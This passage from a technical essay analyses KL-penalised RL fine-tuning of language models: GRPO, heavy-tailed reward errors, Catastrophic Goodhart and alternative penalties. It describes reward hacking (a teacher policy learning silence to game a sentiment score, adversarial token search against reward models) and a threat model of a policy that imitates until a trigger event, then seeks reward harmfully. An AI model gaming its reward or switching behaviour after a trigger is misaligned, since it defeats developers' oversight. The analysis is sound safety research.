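This mixture can also produce more than one balance point. With a perfect checker, β = 0.05, η·C = 1 and a reference that is right about once in 3,000 attempts, the equation balances when 28, 91 or 99.95 per cent of answers are wrong. A run can settle at 28 or 99.95 per cent, but one that starts from the reference stops at 99.95 per cent, having learned almost nothing. When the reward and the penalty follow the same gradient, a choice between right and wrong has only one balance point, at π*.

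### GRPO changes the size of the reward

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) studies GRPO repeated over many rounds with 0/1 rewards. In each round, GRPO subtracts the average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Mroueh derives the best policy for each round and shows that, with a fixed reference, the success rate converges to a fixed point. This point depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty, and on the reference's success rate, and it is always higher than that rate. Because repeated training approaches a limit, the result supports the view that the penalty bounds how far the policy moves from the reference.

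However, the limit differs from the π* of the original reward, because dividing by the standard deviation σ changes the difference in reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to 1/σ. According to the formula for π*, the best policy for that round has log-odds of success 1/(βσ) higher than the reference's. As the success rate approaches 100 per cent, σ shrinks, so the next round has a larger reward difference and a best policy farther from the reference.

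GRPO adds a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. Mroueh notes that without this constant, a fixed point is not guaranteed. If the reference model is right half the time and the constant is removed, the recurrence for the success rate has no fixed point below 100% for any β under about 1.5. The success rate then keeps rising from round to round, even though β and the reference model are fixed.

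In practice, small groups of samples limit this effect. When a model is almost always right, most groups of eight responses contain no wrong answer, and the reward contributes nothing to GRPO's update in those groups. Averaged over all groups, the reward's effect on the update near certainty is the same as that of an unnormalised reward of √7, about 2.6. At β = 0.04, the limit on the rise in log-odds is then about 66, compared with 25 for a raw reward of 1. The same β is therefore a considerably weaker penalty in GRPO than in an algorithm that uses the raw reward.

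### Models that can't represent the optimum

A real network can't change the probability of each response independently, so training can at best find the policy closest to π* that the network can represent. When β is small, that policy may give the same correct answer nearly every time, as in Dymetman's example with five outputs.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, link this kind of concentration to a failure late in training. They trained Qwen and Phi models on reasoning problems with five methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty. With each method, accuracy rose for a time and then dropped abruptly. They attribute the drop to the loss of strategies, which they define as groups of responses that become more or less likely together when training updates the model. On mathematics problems, these groups largely matched recognisable solution methods.

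They prove, under several assumptions about the training settings, that GRPO and two related methods probably concentrate on one strategy for each problem when there is no penalty. They also prove that the penalised optimum concentrates on one strategy if the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by enough relative to β. The penalty can therefore hold a model at a fixed end point where it has lost nearly all its variety, so their explanation of collapse under the penalty doesn't depend on slowed drift.

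This theorem depends on treating each strategy as a single option with one reward. Suppose the reference uses two strategies equally often, and they succeed 95 and 85 per cent of the time. If training can change only how often the model uses each strategy, the optimal model uses the better one exp(0.1/β) times as often as the other. This factor is 12 at β = 0.04 and grows rapidly as β falls. But if training can change every response independently, the optimal model drops the incorrect answers and uses the two strategies in a ratio of about 95 to 85, however small β is.

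In this example, the model collapses onto one strategy because of limits on what it can change. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute lost diversity to the objective itself, and their explanation still applies to a very flexible model when the reference seldom gives an answer. Real networks probably fall between the two cases in the example, since training can both change which strategy a model chooses and make it more accurate within each one.

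The sudden drop in accuracy is harder to explain from the formula. With a correct checker, π* succeeds at least as often as the reference on every training prompt, so a model that approaches it shouldn't become much worse at those prompts. Huang and colleagues argue that high accuracy across many problems requires a minimum number of usable strategies, and that training eventually leaves the model with fewer. If accuracy also falls on the training prompts, the run is no longer improving its own objective, so optimisation has failed, and neither bounded tilt nor slowed drift describes the model's behaviour.

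### Losing variety along the way

A model that can represent π* may still lose variety before reaching it. The ordinary gradient gives already common responses a larger push than rare ones with the same reward. Rad and colleagues show that in GRPO without a penalty, the correct method that was most common at the start eventually displaces all the others. Under the natural gradient, the correct methods keep their original proportions.

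Training with a penalty ends with the correct methods in the same proportions as in the reference. Before then, however, the ordinary gradient favours the common methods, and the penalty restores the original proportions only gradually. A developer who stops before the end may get a model with less variety than either the reference or π*. The penalty and early stopping are therefore not exactly equivalent for the ordinary gradient when there are several correct methods.

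Sampling noise also reduces variety. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) considers training in which every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The average update is zero, but each real update uses a limited number of samples and makes the sampled responses more likely. The paper proves that under certain conditions the expected entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, falls at every step. It also reports a fall when every response earned −1, which makes the loss of variety hard to explain simply by common responses being rewarded more often.

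A fixed reference should limit this random movement. If noise alone would make the variance of a response's log-odds grow by D per unit of training time, a pull of strength β holds the variance at about D/(2β), so halving β doubles the variance. Without the penalty, the variance grows for as long as training continues, so here the penalty limits the drift rather than only slowing it.

This calculation assumes that the pull always acts at its average strength. In practice, the algorithm estimates the penalty from the policy's own responses. Once a response's probability falls to one in a million, the policy has to generate about a million samples before that response is likely to appear again. Until it appears, the penalty cannot directly raise its probability, although updates on other responses may change it indirectly. Training may therefore never restore the response's probability, even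 if the optimum gives it a substantial one.

### Estimates of the penalty with the wrong gradient

Even with unlimited samples, the code may optimise a different penalty from the one in the formula, because an estimate of the KL term can have the correct average value and still give the wrong gradient. Mroueh cites Vojnovic and Yun's analysis of the approximate KL term that GRPO uses in practice.

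Two common estimates of KL(π‖π0) use a response y sampled from the policy π. The first is the log-ratio log(π(y)/π0(y)). The second, w − 1 − log w with w = π0(y)/π(y), is never negative and usually varies less between samples. Both average to the true KL divergence. But changing the model's weights affects KL by changing both the log-ratio of each response and which responses the policy produces. If the code puts either estimate directly into the loss and differentiates it with the samples held fixed, the gradient omits the second effect.

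For the log-ratio, the average gradient is then zero, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. The term adds noise but on average applies no penalty. Subtracting β times the log-ratio from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, gives the correct gradient.

For w − 1 − log w, the average gradient is that of KL(π0‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference's responses. This changes the optimum. The same paper by Huang and colleagues derives the best policy for a penalty in this direction, which in the present notation is

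π(y) = β·π0(y)/(λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. With this penalty, the policy pays a high price for giving up what the reference does often, but almost nothing for taking up something that the reference rarely does.

At β = 0.1, the tilted optimum π* produces the one-in-a-billion trick 0.002 per cent of the time, while the optimum under the reversed penalty produces it 90 per cent of the time. For a behaviour this rare, the second figure is about 1 − β for any β below 1. The reversed penalty still protects some of the old behaviour, because with 0/1 rewards every response keeps at least β/(1 + β) of its original probability, or 9 per cent at β = 0.1.

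The correct and reversed penalties also differ in how the trick spreads over time. In the idealised run with the correct penalty and β = 0.1, the trick's log-odds can rise by at most 10, but they would have to rise by 20.7 for the trick to reach half of all responses. Under the reversed penalty, the reward pushes the log-odds up with a strength of 1, while the penalty pulls them back with a strength of only about 0.1 as long as the trick is rare. The trick therefore reaches half of all responses at about t = 23, compared with t = 20.7 without any penalty. The reversed penalty has an end point, but for this behaviour it only slows the rise by about 10 per cent until the trick makes up nearly all responses.

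## Heavy-tailed reward errors

The proven limit on how far the tilted optimum π* can be from the reference doesn't cover reward models whose scores have no ceiling. If extreme scores are common enough, the average Z in the formula for π* is infinite, and the formula no longer gives a policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case policies arbitrarily close to the reference can have arbitrarily high reward, and that these policies may be no better than the reference at what the developer wanted.

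Kwa and colleagues distinguish the proxy reward U, which training optimises, from the true utility V, which the developer wants. The error is X = U − V. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and their results depend on how often the overrating is extreme.

### What makes a tail heavy

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Formally, exp(ax)·P(X > x) grows without limit for every a above zero. Power laws such as x⁻³, the log-normal distribution and a tail of exp(−√x) all meet this definition. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and the exponential distribution is too, but only just. If P(X > x) = exp(−x), then multiplying by exp(x/2) leaves exp(−x/2), which shrinks to zero.

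Extreme values are far more likely under a heavy tail. With a tail of x⁻³, the probability of a value above 100 is one in a million, compared with about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for an exponential tail of rate 1.

When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is extreme and the other is ordinary. So if the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, a very high proxy reward most likely comes from a very large error.

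### High reward at almost no cost

Theorem 1 of the paper applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. Another distribution can always be found that reaches any chosen mean, however high, while keeping its KL divergence from the original within any chosen positive limit, however small.

The proof constructs it. Choose a constant c and a threshold t larger than c. Scale up the probability of exceeding t until it equals c/t, and scale down the probability of everything else so that the total is still one. This moves a probability of about c/t from ordinary values to values above t, so the mean rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about

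(c/t) · log(1/P(X > t))

With a heavy tail, log(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than t. For any positive number a, it is less than a·t once t is large enough, and the KL divergence is then less than a·c. So as the threshold t rises, the KL divergence approaches zero while the gain stays at c or more.

The table shows this calculation for c = 10. The heavy-tailed distribution starts at 1 and exceeds x with probability x⁻³. Its values above t average 1.5t, so the mean rises by about 15 rather than 10. The light-tailed distribution is exponential with rate 1.

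| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Rise in mean, tail x⁻³ | KL in nats, tail x⁻³ | Rise in mean, exponential | KL in nats, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, log(1/P(X > t)) is exactly t, so raising the threshold doesn't reduce the KL divergence needed. Other ways of raising an exponential mean by 10 need less, but the minimum is still 7.6 nats. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the minimum is 50 nats.

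With the heavy tail, the gain can grow while the KL divergence stays negligible. Setting c = 10,000 and the threshold to one billion raises the mean by 15,000 with a KL divergence of 0.0005 nats. At β = 1, the penalty would subtract only 0.0005 units of reward from that gain.

Mean reward can keep rising while KL divergence stays bounded even if the reward's tail is lighter than a power law. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, analyse a rule that usually picks one of n values at random but occasionally picks the largest. Similarly, a policy could normally answer as the reference would but, with probability 1/log n, draw n responses from the reference and return the highest-scoring one. Its KL divergence from the reference is below 1 nat for every n. If the probability that the reward exceeds x is exp(−√x),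 the mean reward rises by about 15 when n is a million and by about 29 when n is a trillion. If that probability is exp(−x), the rise is less than 1 for every n.

### From numbers to text

Theorem 1 is about distributions of numbers, but training changes a distribution over text. Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, using the facts that adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text and that the reward depends only on the finished response.

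Under these conditions, the construction multiplies the probability of every response that scores above the threshold t by one factor and that of every other response by another. To sample from the new distribution one token at a time, the policy gives each next token its probability under that distribution, given the preceding tokens. The KL divergence between the two policies equals the divergence between their reward distributions, because responses on the same side of the threshold keep their relative probabilities.

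The first property fails for an agent in an environment with chance events. For example, if the reward depends on a share price that the agent can't influence, the agent can't make a lucky price more likely by changing its own probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to such tasks.

A policy of this kind would be hard to detect from its outputs. In the last row of the table, it behaves exactly like the reference in all but one response in 100,000. Someone who read 10,000 of its responses would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing unusual.

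### What happens to the true utility

By Theorem 2, if a quantity is light-tailed under the reference, a policy at a limited KL divergence can raise its mean only by a limited amount, which shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For a normally distributed utility with a standard deviation of 1, the largest possible rise is √(2·KL), which is 0.55 at 0.15 nats and 0.024 at 0.0003 nats.

Corollary 1 combines these theorems. If the true utility is light-tailed but errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their KL divergence goes to zero and their true utility approaches a value no higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. The corollary doesn't require the error to be independent of the utility.

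"Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation has not improved the average response, which may be as good as before. If utility has a heavy tail on the low side, a few responses that are bad enough can also pull average utility far below the reference model's, again with almost no KL divergence.

Keeping only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold can have the same weakness as optimising with a KL penalty. If the error is independent of the utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of the responses that pass returns to the average for all responses as the threshold rises (Theorem 5). Nearly all of them pass because of a huge error, and the error's tail is so flat that needing slightly more or less error barely changes a response's chance of passing. Their utility is therefore distributed nearly as it was before selection. If the independent error's tail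 instead falls faster than every exponential, and utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the selected responses grows without limit as the threshold rises (Theorem 6).

### No optimum at any penalty coefficient

The problem also appears in the closed form. For any number u, Z is at least exp(u/β)·P(U > u), because responses scoring above u contribute at least that much to the average. If U is heavy-tailed, this quantity grows without limit as u increases, so Z is infinite no matter how large β makes the penalty.

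If Z is infinite, the objective has no maximum, so whatever policy training has reached, another one scores higher. To see why, suppose we replace every reward above some cap B with B. Z is then finite, and the best policy for the capped rewards scores β·log Z. Restoring the original rewards can only raise that policy's score. As B rises, the capped Z grows without limit, and so do the scores of these policies.

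The same argument also yields Theorem 1. Suppose the reference's average reward is zero and β is large. There is a policy whose reward minus β times its KL divergence is as high as we like, so its reward is more than β times its KL divergence. We use this policy for a small share of responses, just large enough to make the average reward M, and use the reference for the rest. The mixture's KL divergence is then at most M/β. Since β can be as large as we like, the mixture can have an average reward of M while its KL divergence from the reference is close to zero.

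Exponential tails are a borderline case. If the reward has an exponential tail of rate λ, Z is finite only for β above 1/λ. For λ = 1, the optimum is another exponential distribution, with mean β/(β − 1). At β = 2, its mean is 2 and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.31 nats. The mean rises to 11 and the divergence to 7.6 nats at β = 1.1, and at β = 1.01 the mean is 101 and the divergence is 95 nats. There is no optimum when β is 1 or below.

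| Reward under the reference | β for which an optimum exists | KL of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Between a and b | Any | At most (b − a)/β |
| Bell curve, standard deviation σ | Any | σ²/(2β²) |
| Exponential, rate λ | Above 1/λ | Grows without limit as β falls to 1/λ |
| Heavy-tailed | None | No optimum |

Bounded tilt therefore depends on the reward's tail as well as on the penalty. In the idealised run described earlier, the policy is proportional to π0·exp(s·r), where s rises with training time and approaches 1/β. For an exponential reward of rate 1, the average reward becomes infinite when s reaches 1. Without a penalty, this happens at training time 1. A penalty with β = 0.1 only delays it to 1.05, and one with β = 0.5 to 1.39. Above β = 1, s never reaches 1, and the run settles at an optimum. With a heavy-tailed reward, the formula breaks down as soon as training starts, because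 exp(s·r) has an infinite average for every positive s. A real run draws a limited number of samples, so its average reward stays finite, but the run has no end point to settle at.

### Light-tailed errors that are independent of utility

Theorem 4, the paper's positive result, is that the average utility of the best policy goes to infinity as β goes to 0 if the utility and the error are both light-tailed and the utility has no upper limit. The error must also be independent of the utility, a condition that appears in the paper's discussion but not in the formal statement. Without it the claim is false. For example, if the utility V follows a bell curve and the error X is −2V, then the reward U = V + X equals −V, and optimising U lowers the utility without limit.

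The last step of the printed proof assumes the conclusion. When optima exist, the tilted formula gives a more direct argument. Since U = V + X, the weight exp(U/β) is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If the error X is independent of the utility V, π* therefore tilts each separately, and the utility has the same distribution as it would if the reward contained no error.

The error still increases the KL divergence needed for a given improvement in utility. Suppose utility and error both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The optimum raises average utility by 1/β at a KL divergence of 5/β² nats, so a divergence of 5 nats raises it by 1. With no error, the same divergence would raise it by 3.2.

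Exponential tails count as light-tailed under the paper's definition, but they can violate the theorem's assumption that an optimum exists as β goes all the way to 0. Suppose the error has an exponential tail of rate 1 and the utility has one of rate 2, so that average utility under the reference is 0.5. As β falls towards 1, the average error under π* goes to infinity, while average utility rises only to 1. Below 1 there is no optimum, and a policy can raise its proxy reward without limit by increasing the error alone. If the rates were swapped, average utility would go to infinity as β fell towards 1, and the average error would rise only to 1.

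Theorem 4 therefore holds for tails that fall faster than every exponential, as a bell curve's do. For exponential tails, the outcome depends on whether the utility or the error has the heavier tail. Kwa and colleagues do impose this stricter condition on the error in Theorem 6, their result about thresholds.

They also accept that independence probably fails in practice, and they show that a weaker assumption isn't enough. In their example, utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exactly right about responses more than one standard deviation from the average. For the others, its error averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2. The reward model is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to mediocre responses, since only they can have large errors. As the selection threshold rises, average utility approaches 1,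 not 0 as the paper says, because the better of the mediocre responses need smaller errors to pass. Their point still holds, since average utility stops rising.

Kwa and colleagues also use this dependence to explain overoptimization in experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which true quality fell as optimization continued. Light-tailed, independent errors would not produce such a fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with high errors tend to have features that people dislike, although they also say the reward models in those experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors.

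### Measuring the tails of reward models

Nobody can observe the error directly, so Kwa and colleagues measured the reward. They argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error, since two heavy-tailed quantities would have to cancel for their sum to be light-tailed.

They examined two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. First they scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Then they had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

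The Pythia model's scores on random tokens roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's scores on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a bell curve, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy-tailed distribution. The Hill estimator, which uses the largest observations to estimate how slowly a tail falls, gave about 0.20 for the highest scores but fluctuated elsewhere. On the usual scale, a stable value of 0.20 would indicate a heavy, power-law tail of x⁻⁵. Kwa and colleagues judged the result consistent with a light tail. They gave more weight to the scores on Llama's texts, because a chat model is a more realistic reference than random tokens.

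A sample of 16,000 texts gives little information about responses with a probability of one in a billion, the probability of a value above 1,000 in the x⁻³ example. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring text with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which Haize Labs developed to find inputs that make chat models ignore their safety training. The method repeatedly changes tokens in a sequence to increase a score. After 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens, the highest score on Starling was 2.2377, compared with an average of 0.3329 for ordinary text.

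Producing this sequence would gain a penalised policy very little reward for the KL divergence it adds. The sequence's log-probability under Llama is about −1,340, so a policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would be 13.35 nats from the reference. The average reward would rise by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or about 0.019. The paper prints 0.02571, which comes from adding the two scores instead of subtracting them. With a bell-shaped reward, tilting could raise the average by 5.2 standard deviations for the same 13.35 nats.

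Under the balance rule from the one-in-a-billion example, this sequence would begin to dominate the optimum only at β below about 0.0014. At β = 0.1, it would need to score about 134 points above the average, but it scored 1.9 above. But the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues say stronger methods might find much higher scores.

### Evidence since 2024

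Later researchers mostly agree that ordinary reward models look light-tailed on ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues report that widely used open reward models often appear approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data, so the team artificially made the tail heavy to study the effects.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps at β = 1, using a small reward model, and judged the results with a stronger one. Before training, they raised the absolute value of each reward to the power of 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but stretches the extremes. At a power of 8, for example, a reward of 2 becomes 256. With the original rewards, the two reward models' scores did not clearly diverge. At the higher powers, the training reward generally kept rising as KL increased, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed.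 Adding heavy-tailed noise to the rewards had a similar effect.

This is a plausible demonstration of the danger, but not a close test of the theorem. Raising rewards to a high power changes their scale as well as their tail, and a larger scale weakens a fixed penalty. Standard GRPO also normalises rewards within each group, so in a group of eight an outlier's normalised reward can't exceed √7, however large the original reward. The unlimited gains in Theorem 1 therefore can't explain the collapse. A likelier cause is that outliers dominate individual updates, as Zhang and colleagues also suggest.

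In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack a frozen 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They passed the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model, without the prompt, so that nonsensical sequences could earn high scores. With the KL penalty at β = 1, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's. The Skywork score kept rising as KL increased, while a second reward model's score rose and then fell.

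Even so, a tail can be heavier than a bell curve's without being heavy in the theorem's sense, as an exponential tail is. The theorem also depends on the reward's tail under the reference model, whereas this experiment measured rewards from a policy trained to find exploits. The experiment does show that a reward model can look well behaved on ordinary text and still give very high scores to text that training finds later.

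The 2024 measurements are also limited because they pooled texts with random openings, while Z has a separate value for each prompt. An objective could have an optimum on most prompts and none on a few. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail separately for 500 prompts from the AlpacaFarm dataset, using 1,024 responses to each, and found that it varied greatly. But they first scaled the rewards to between 0 and 1, and they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum, which is almost the opposite of a rare, enormous score. Their results are evidence that the top of the reward distribution differs from prompt to prompt, but not that any prompt has a heavy tail in Kwa and colleagues' sense.

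Theorists have not settled the heavy-tailed case either. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for penalised learning with an imperfect model of the reward, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

### Whether training would find these policies

Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training with a heavy-tailed reward must end in catastrophic Goodhart. The policies in Theorem 1 are one family among many that score highly, and the training process determines which one a run approaches. They think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case the true utility might grow too. The KL penalty would then slow the policy's drift from the base model without limiting how far it moves.

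Sampling also makes the most extreme policies hard to reach. In the x⁻³ example, if the policy stayed at the reference, a run of two million samples, the length of Ziegler and colleagues' main experiments, would have a 0.2 per cent chance of containing a reward above 1,000, and its highest reward would typically be a little over 100. Learning from the highest-reward response might make higher rewards more likely, but training would have to reach the extreme policies in stages.

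Kwa and colleagues are more worried about runs that hold the KL divergence at a target by adjusting β, as Ziegler and colleagues did. For a fixed amount of KL, the policy can gain far more reward from extreme errors than from improving quality. With 10 nats devoted entirely to a bell-shaped utility, the policy could raise the average by 4.5 standard deviations. In the x⁻³ example, the same 10 nats would let it produce rewards above one million about a quarter of the time, for an average reward of about 380,000. Kwa and colleagues therefore expect true utility to end up near the reference's level, but they support this with a simple model of the trade-off and not a proof.

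### Finite outputs and clipped rewards

A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many responses, so its reward cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, and π* always exists. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range.

Even when a finite optimum exists, it can be a bad one. If every reward above 1,000 in the x⁻³ example is counted as exactly 1,000, an optimum exists, and one response in a billion under the reference gets the maximum reward. Such responses make up about half of the optimal policy's output at β = 48 and nearly all of it at β = 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy is about 21 nats from the reference, well within the proven limit of 999.

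A lower cap helps much more. With a cap of 10, responses at the cap make up half of the optimum's output only when β is close to 1. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Clipping limits the reward an error can earn, but it doesn't improve the overrated responses. The optimum produces the responses at the cap in the same relative proportions as the reference does, so if most of the reference's capped responses are there because of errors, most of the optimum's are too.

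Clipping each response's reward caps what a single extreme response can contribute, but applying a bounded function to the average reward instead makes the problem worse. A policy can then reach almost the full value of that function through a few extreme responses while adding almost no KL divergence, and improving its other responses would add almost nothing. Kwa and colleagues conclude that all near-optimal policies for such an objective have a true utility close to the reference model's.

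Clipping discards useful information when extreme rewards are accurate. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. In Atari games, researchers routinely clip changes in the score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues cite this as a case where changing the reward can be harmless, because the score was not exactly what anyone wanted.

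## Cheap departures when rewards are bounded, and other penalties

With bounded rewards, the optimum of the penalised objective lies within a known distance of the reference model. But developers usually care about the distance from the people whose behaviour the reference learned to imitate. If the reference gives too much probability to something those people would never do, a policy can adopt it and incur only a small KL penalty, even when no reward is extreme.

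Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a careful imitator must have this weakness in unfamiliar situations. Their utility function stays between 0 and 1, so the argument doesn't depend on heavy tails.

### Why an uncertain imitator makes odd behaviour cheap

Training a model to predict human behaviour keeps KL(people‖model) small, which averages over what people did. If the model gives a 1 per cent probability to something people never do, and otherwise matches them, this divergence is only about 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero KL from the model, but KL(policy‖people) is infinite because the policy sometimes does what people never do. Keeping the policy close to the model therefore doesn't guarantee that it is close to the people.

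Cohen and colleagues then work out how much probability an ideal imitator leaves for such behaviour. Their reference is a Bayesian predictor that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the demonstrator. It averages the programs' predictions, giving a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Any program that fits the behaviour so far can be altered to switch to a nearly reward-maximising policy if some event happens. If the added instruction takes Δ bits, the altered program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The two programs make identical predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data from before then can separate them.

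When the event happens, the imitator assigns a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to the reward-maximising behaviour, even if no demonstrator would ever behave that way. A policy that switches to this behaviour has a KL divergence of at most Δ·log 2 nats from the imitator. (The paper prints Δ/log 2, which is about twice as large.) A 100-bit instruction therefore adds at most about 69 nats over the rest of the agent's life, however long that is. If rewards are summed over steps, an extra 0.1 per step offsets this penalty within about 690 steps at β = 1.

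More training data barely helps a KL penalty hold a policy near its reference model. The policy can imitate the reference perfectly, with no penalty, until an unprecedented event occurs, and then switch. There is always a future event that is new and easy to describe, such as the arrival of a round-numbered date. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

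No computer can run this ideal predictor, and the theorem shows only that a high-reward policy with a small KL penalty exists, not that training finds it. The danger also depends on the assumption that nearly maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward signal.

### A teacher who says nothing

To look for the same weakness in a real model, Cohen and colleagues simulated a conversation between a teacher and a student, with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, as the reference. A policy built on Mixtral wrote the teacher's lines, and Mixtral itself wrote the student's. A classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply between 0 and 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

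They first tried a fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a coefficient that worked. Once the agent discovered a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When the penalty was strong enough to prevent this, the agent never started to learn. They therefore designed the network so that the KL divergence over a whole conversation could not exceed a set budget, which they raised gradually to 10 or 20 nats. This rules out unlimited drift, so the experiment tests how badly a policy can behave within a fixed distance of the base model.

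With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. It used much of its budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted further silence, so staying silent added very little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher used almost all its budget on the same pattern and had moderate success, but couldn't produce it reliably.

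When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it judged the original Mixtral better than the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher 85 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total KL budget the same. Although the average KL per token halved, silence was about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total KL divergence instead of the KL per token.

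A policy that always stays silent can have a KL divergence of 10 nats or less from the reference only if the reference stays silent in at least one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a shy student with silence. They conclude that simple, inhuman behaviour is more probable under Mixtral than among people, though they didn't check this against Mixtral's training data. The evidence comes from six runs, after they discarded a 10-nat run that had learned much less than the others. They acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's claim that nearly optimal policies are simple.

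### An imitator that asks for help

Their proposed remedy keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reference with a "pessimistic" imitator. This imitator considers only the hypotheses about the demonstrator that remain reasonably probable, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three equally plausible hypotheses give silence probabilities of 10, 1 and 0 per cent. A Bayesian imitator would average these to 3.7 per cent. The pessimistic imitator would give silence a probability of zero, so any policy with a finite KL divergence from it could never choose silence.

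These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. As long as the true hypothesis is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second.

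Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model, so Cohen and colleagues have not run experiments with it. They expect it to allow "decently-superhuman performance" at most, since it rules out anything the demonstrators might never do. The agent asks for help less and less often but may never stop asking.

### Why chi-squared is stricter

Another approach keeps the ordinary reference and makes rare behaviour more expensive. The chi-squared divergence is

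χ²(π‖π0) = E0[(π/π0 − 1)²]

where E0 is the average over the reference's responses. It also equals the policy's average of π/π0, minus one. A policy that always does something the reference does with probability p has a KL divergence of log(1/p) but a chi-squared divergence of 1/p − 1. For behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 responses, these are 10 nats and about 22,000.

Cohen and colleagues warn against the opposite change, to total variation distance, which measures only how much probability moves. The penalty for moving 1 per cent of the probability to a behaviour is then the same whether the reference does it often or never. They prove that a policy under this constraint increases the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even when the reference is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

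The benefit of chi-squared follows from a short calculation. Let X be any quantity with mean m and variance Var(X) under the reference. Since π/π0 − 1 averages zero under the reference,

E[X] − m = E0[(π/π0 − 1)·(X − m)]

where E[X] is the mean under the policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares, and so

|E[X] − m| ≤ √(Var(X)·χ²(π‖π0))

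If X is the reward model's error, this inequality limits how much reward a policy can gain from errors. The limit shrinks to zero as the chi-squared divergence does, and it holds for heavy-tailed errors as long as their variance is finite.

In the earlier x⁻³ example, with c = 10 and a threshold of 1,000, the policy raised the mean by 15 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Its chi-squared divergence is about 0.01²/10⁻⁹ = 100,000, because it exceeds the threshold 1 per cent of the time instead of once in a billion. In general the chi-squared divergence is about c²·t, so it grows with the threshold t while the KL divergence shrinks. Since X has a variance of 0.75, any policy that raises the mean by 15 must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 15²/0.75 = 300.

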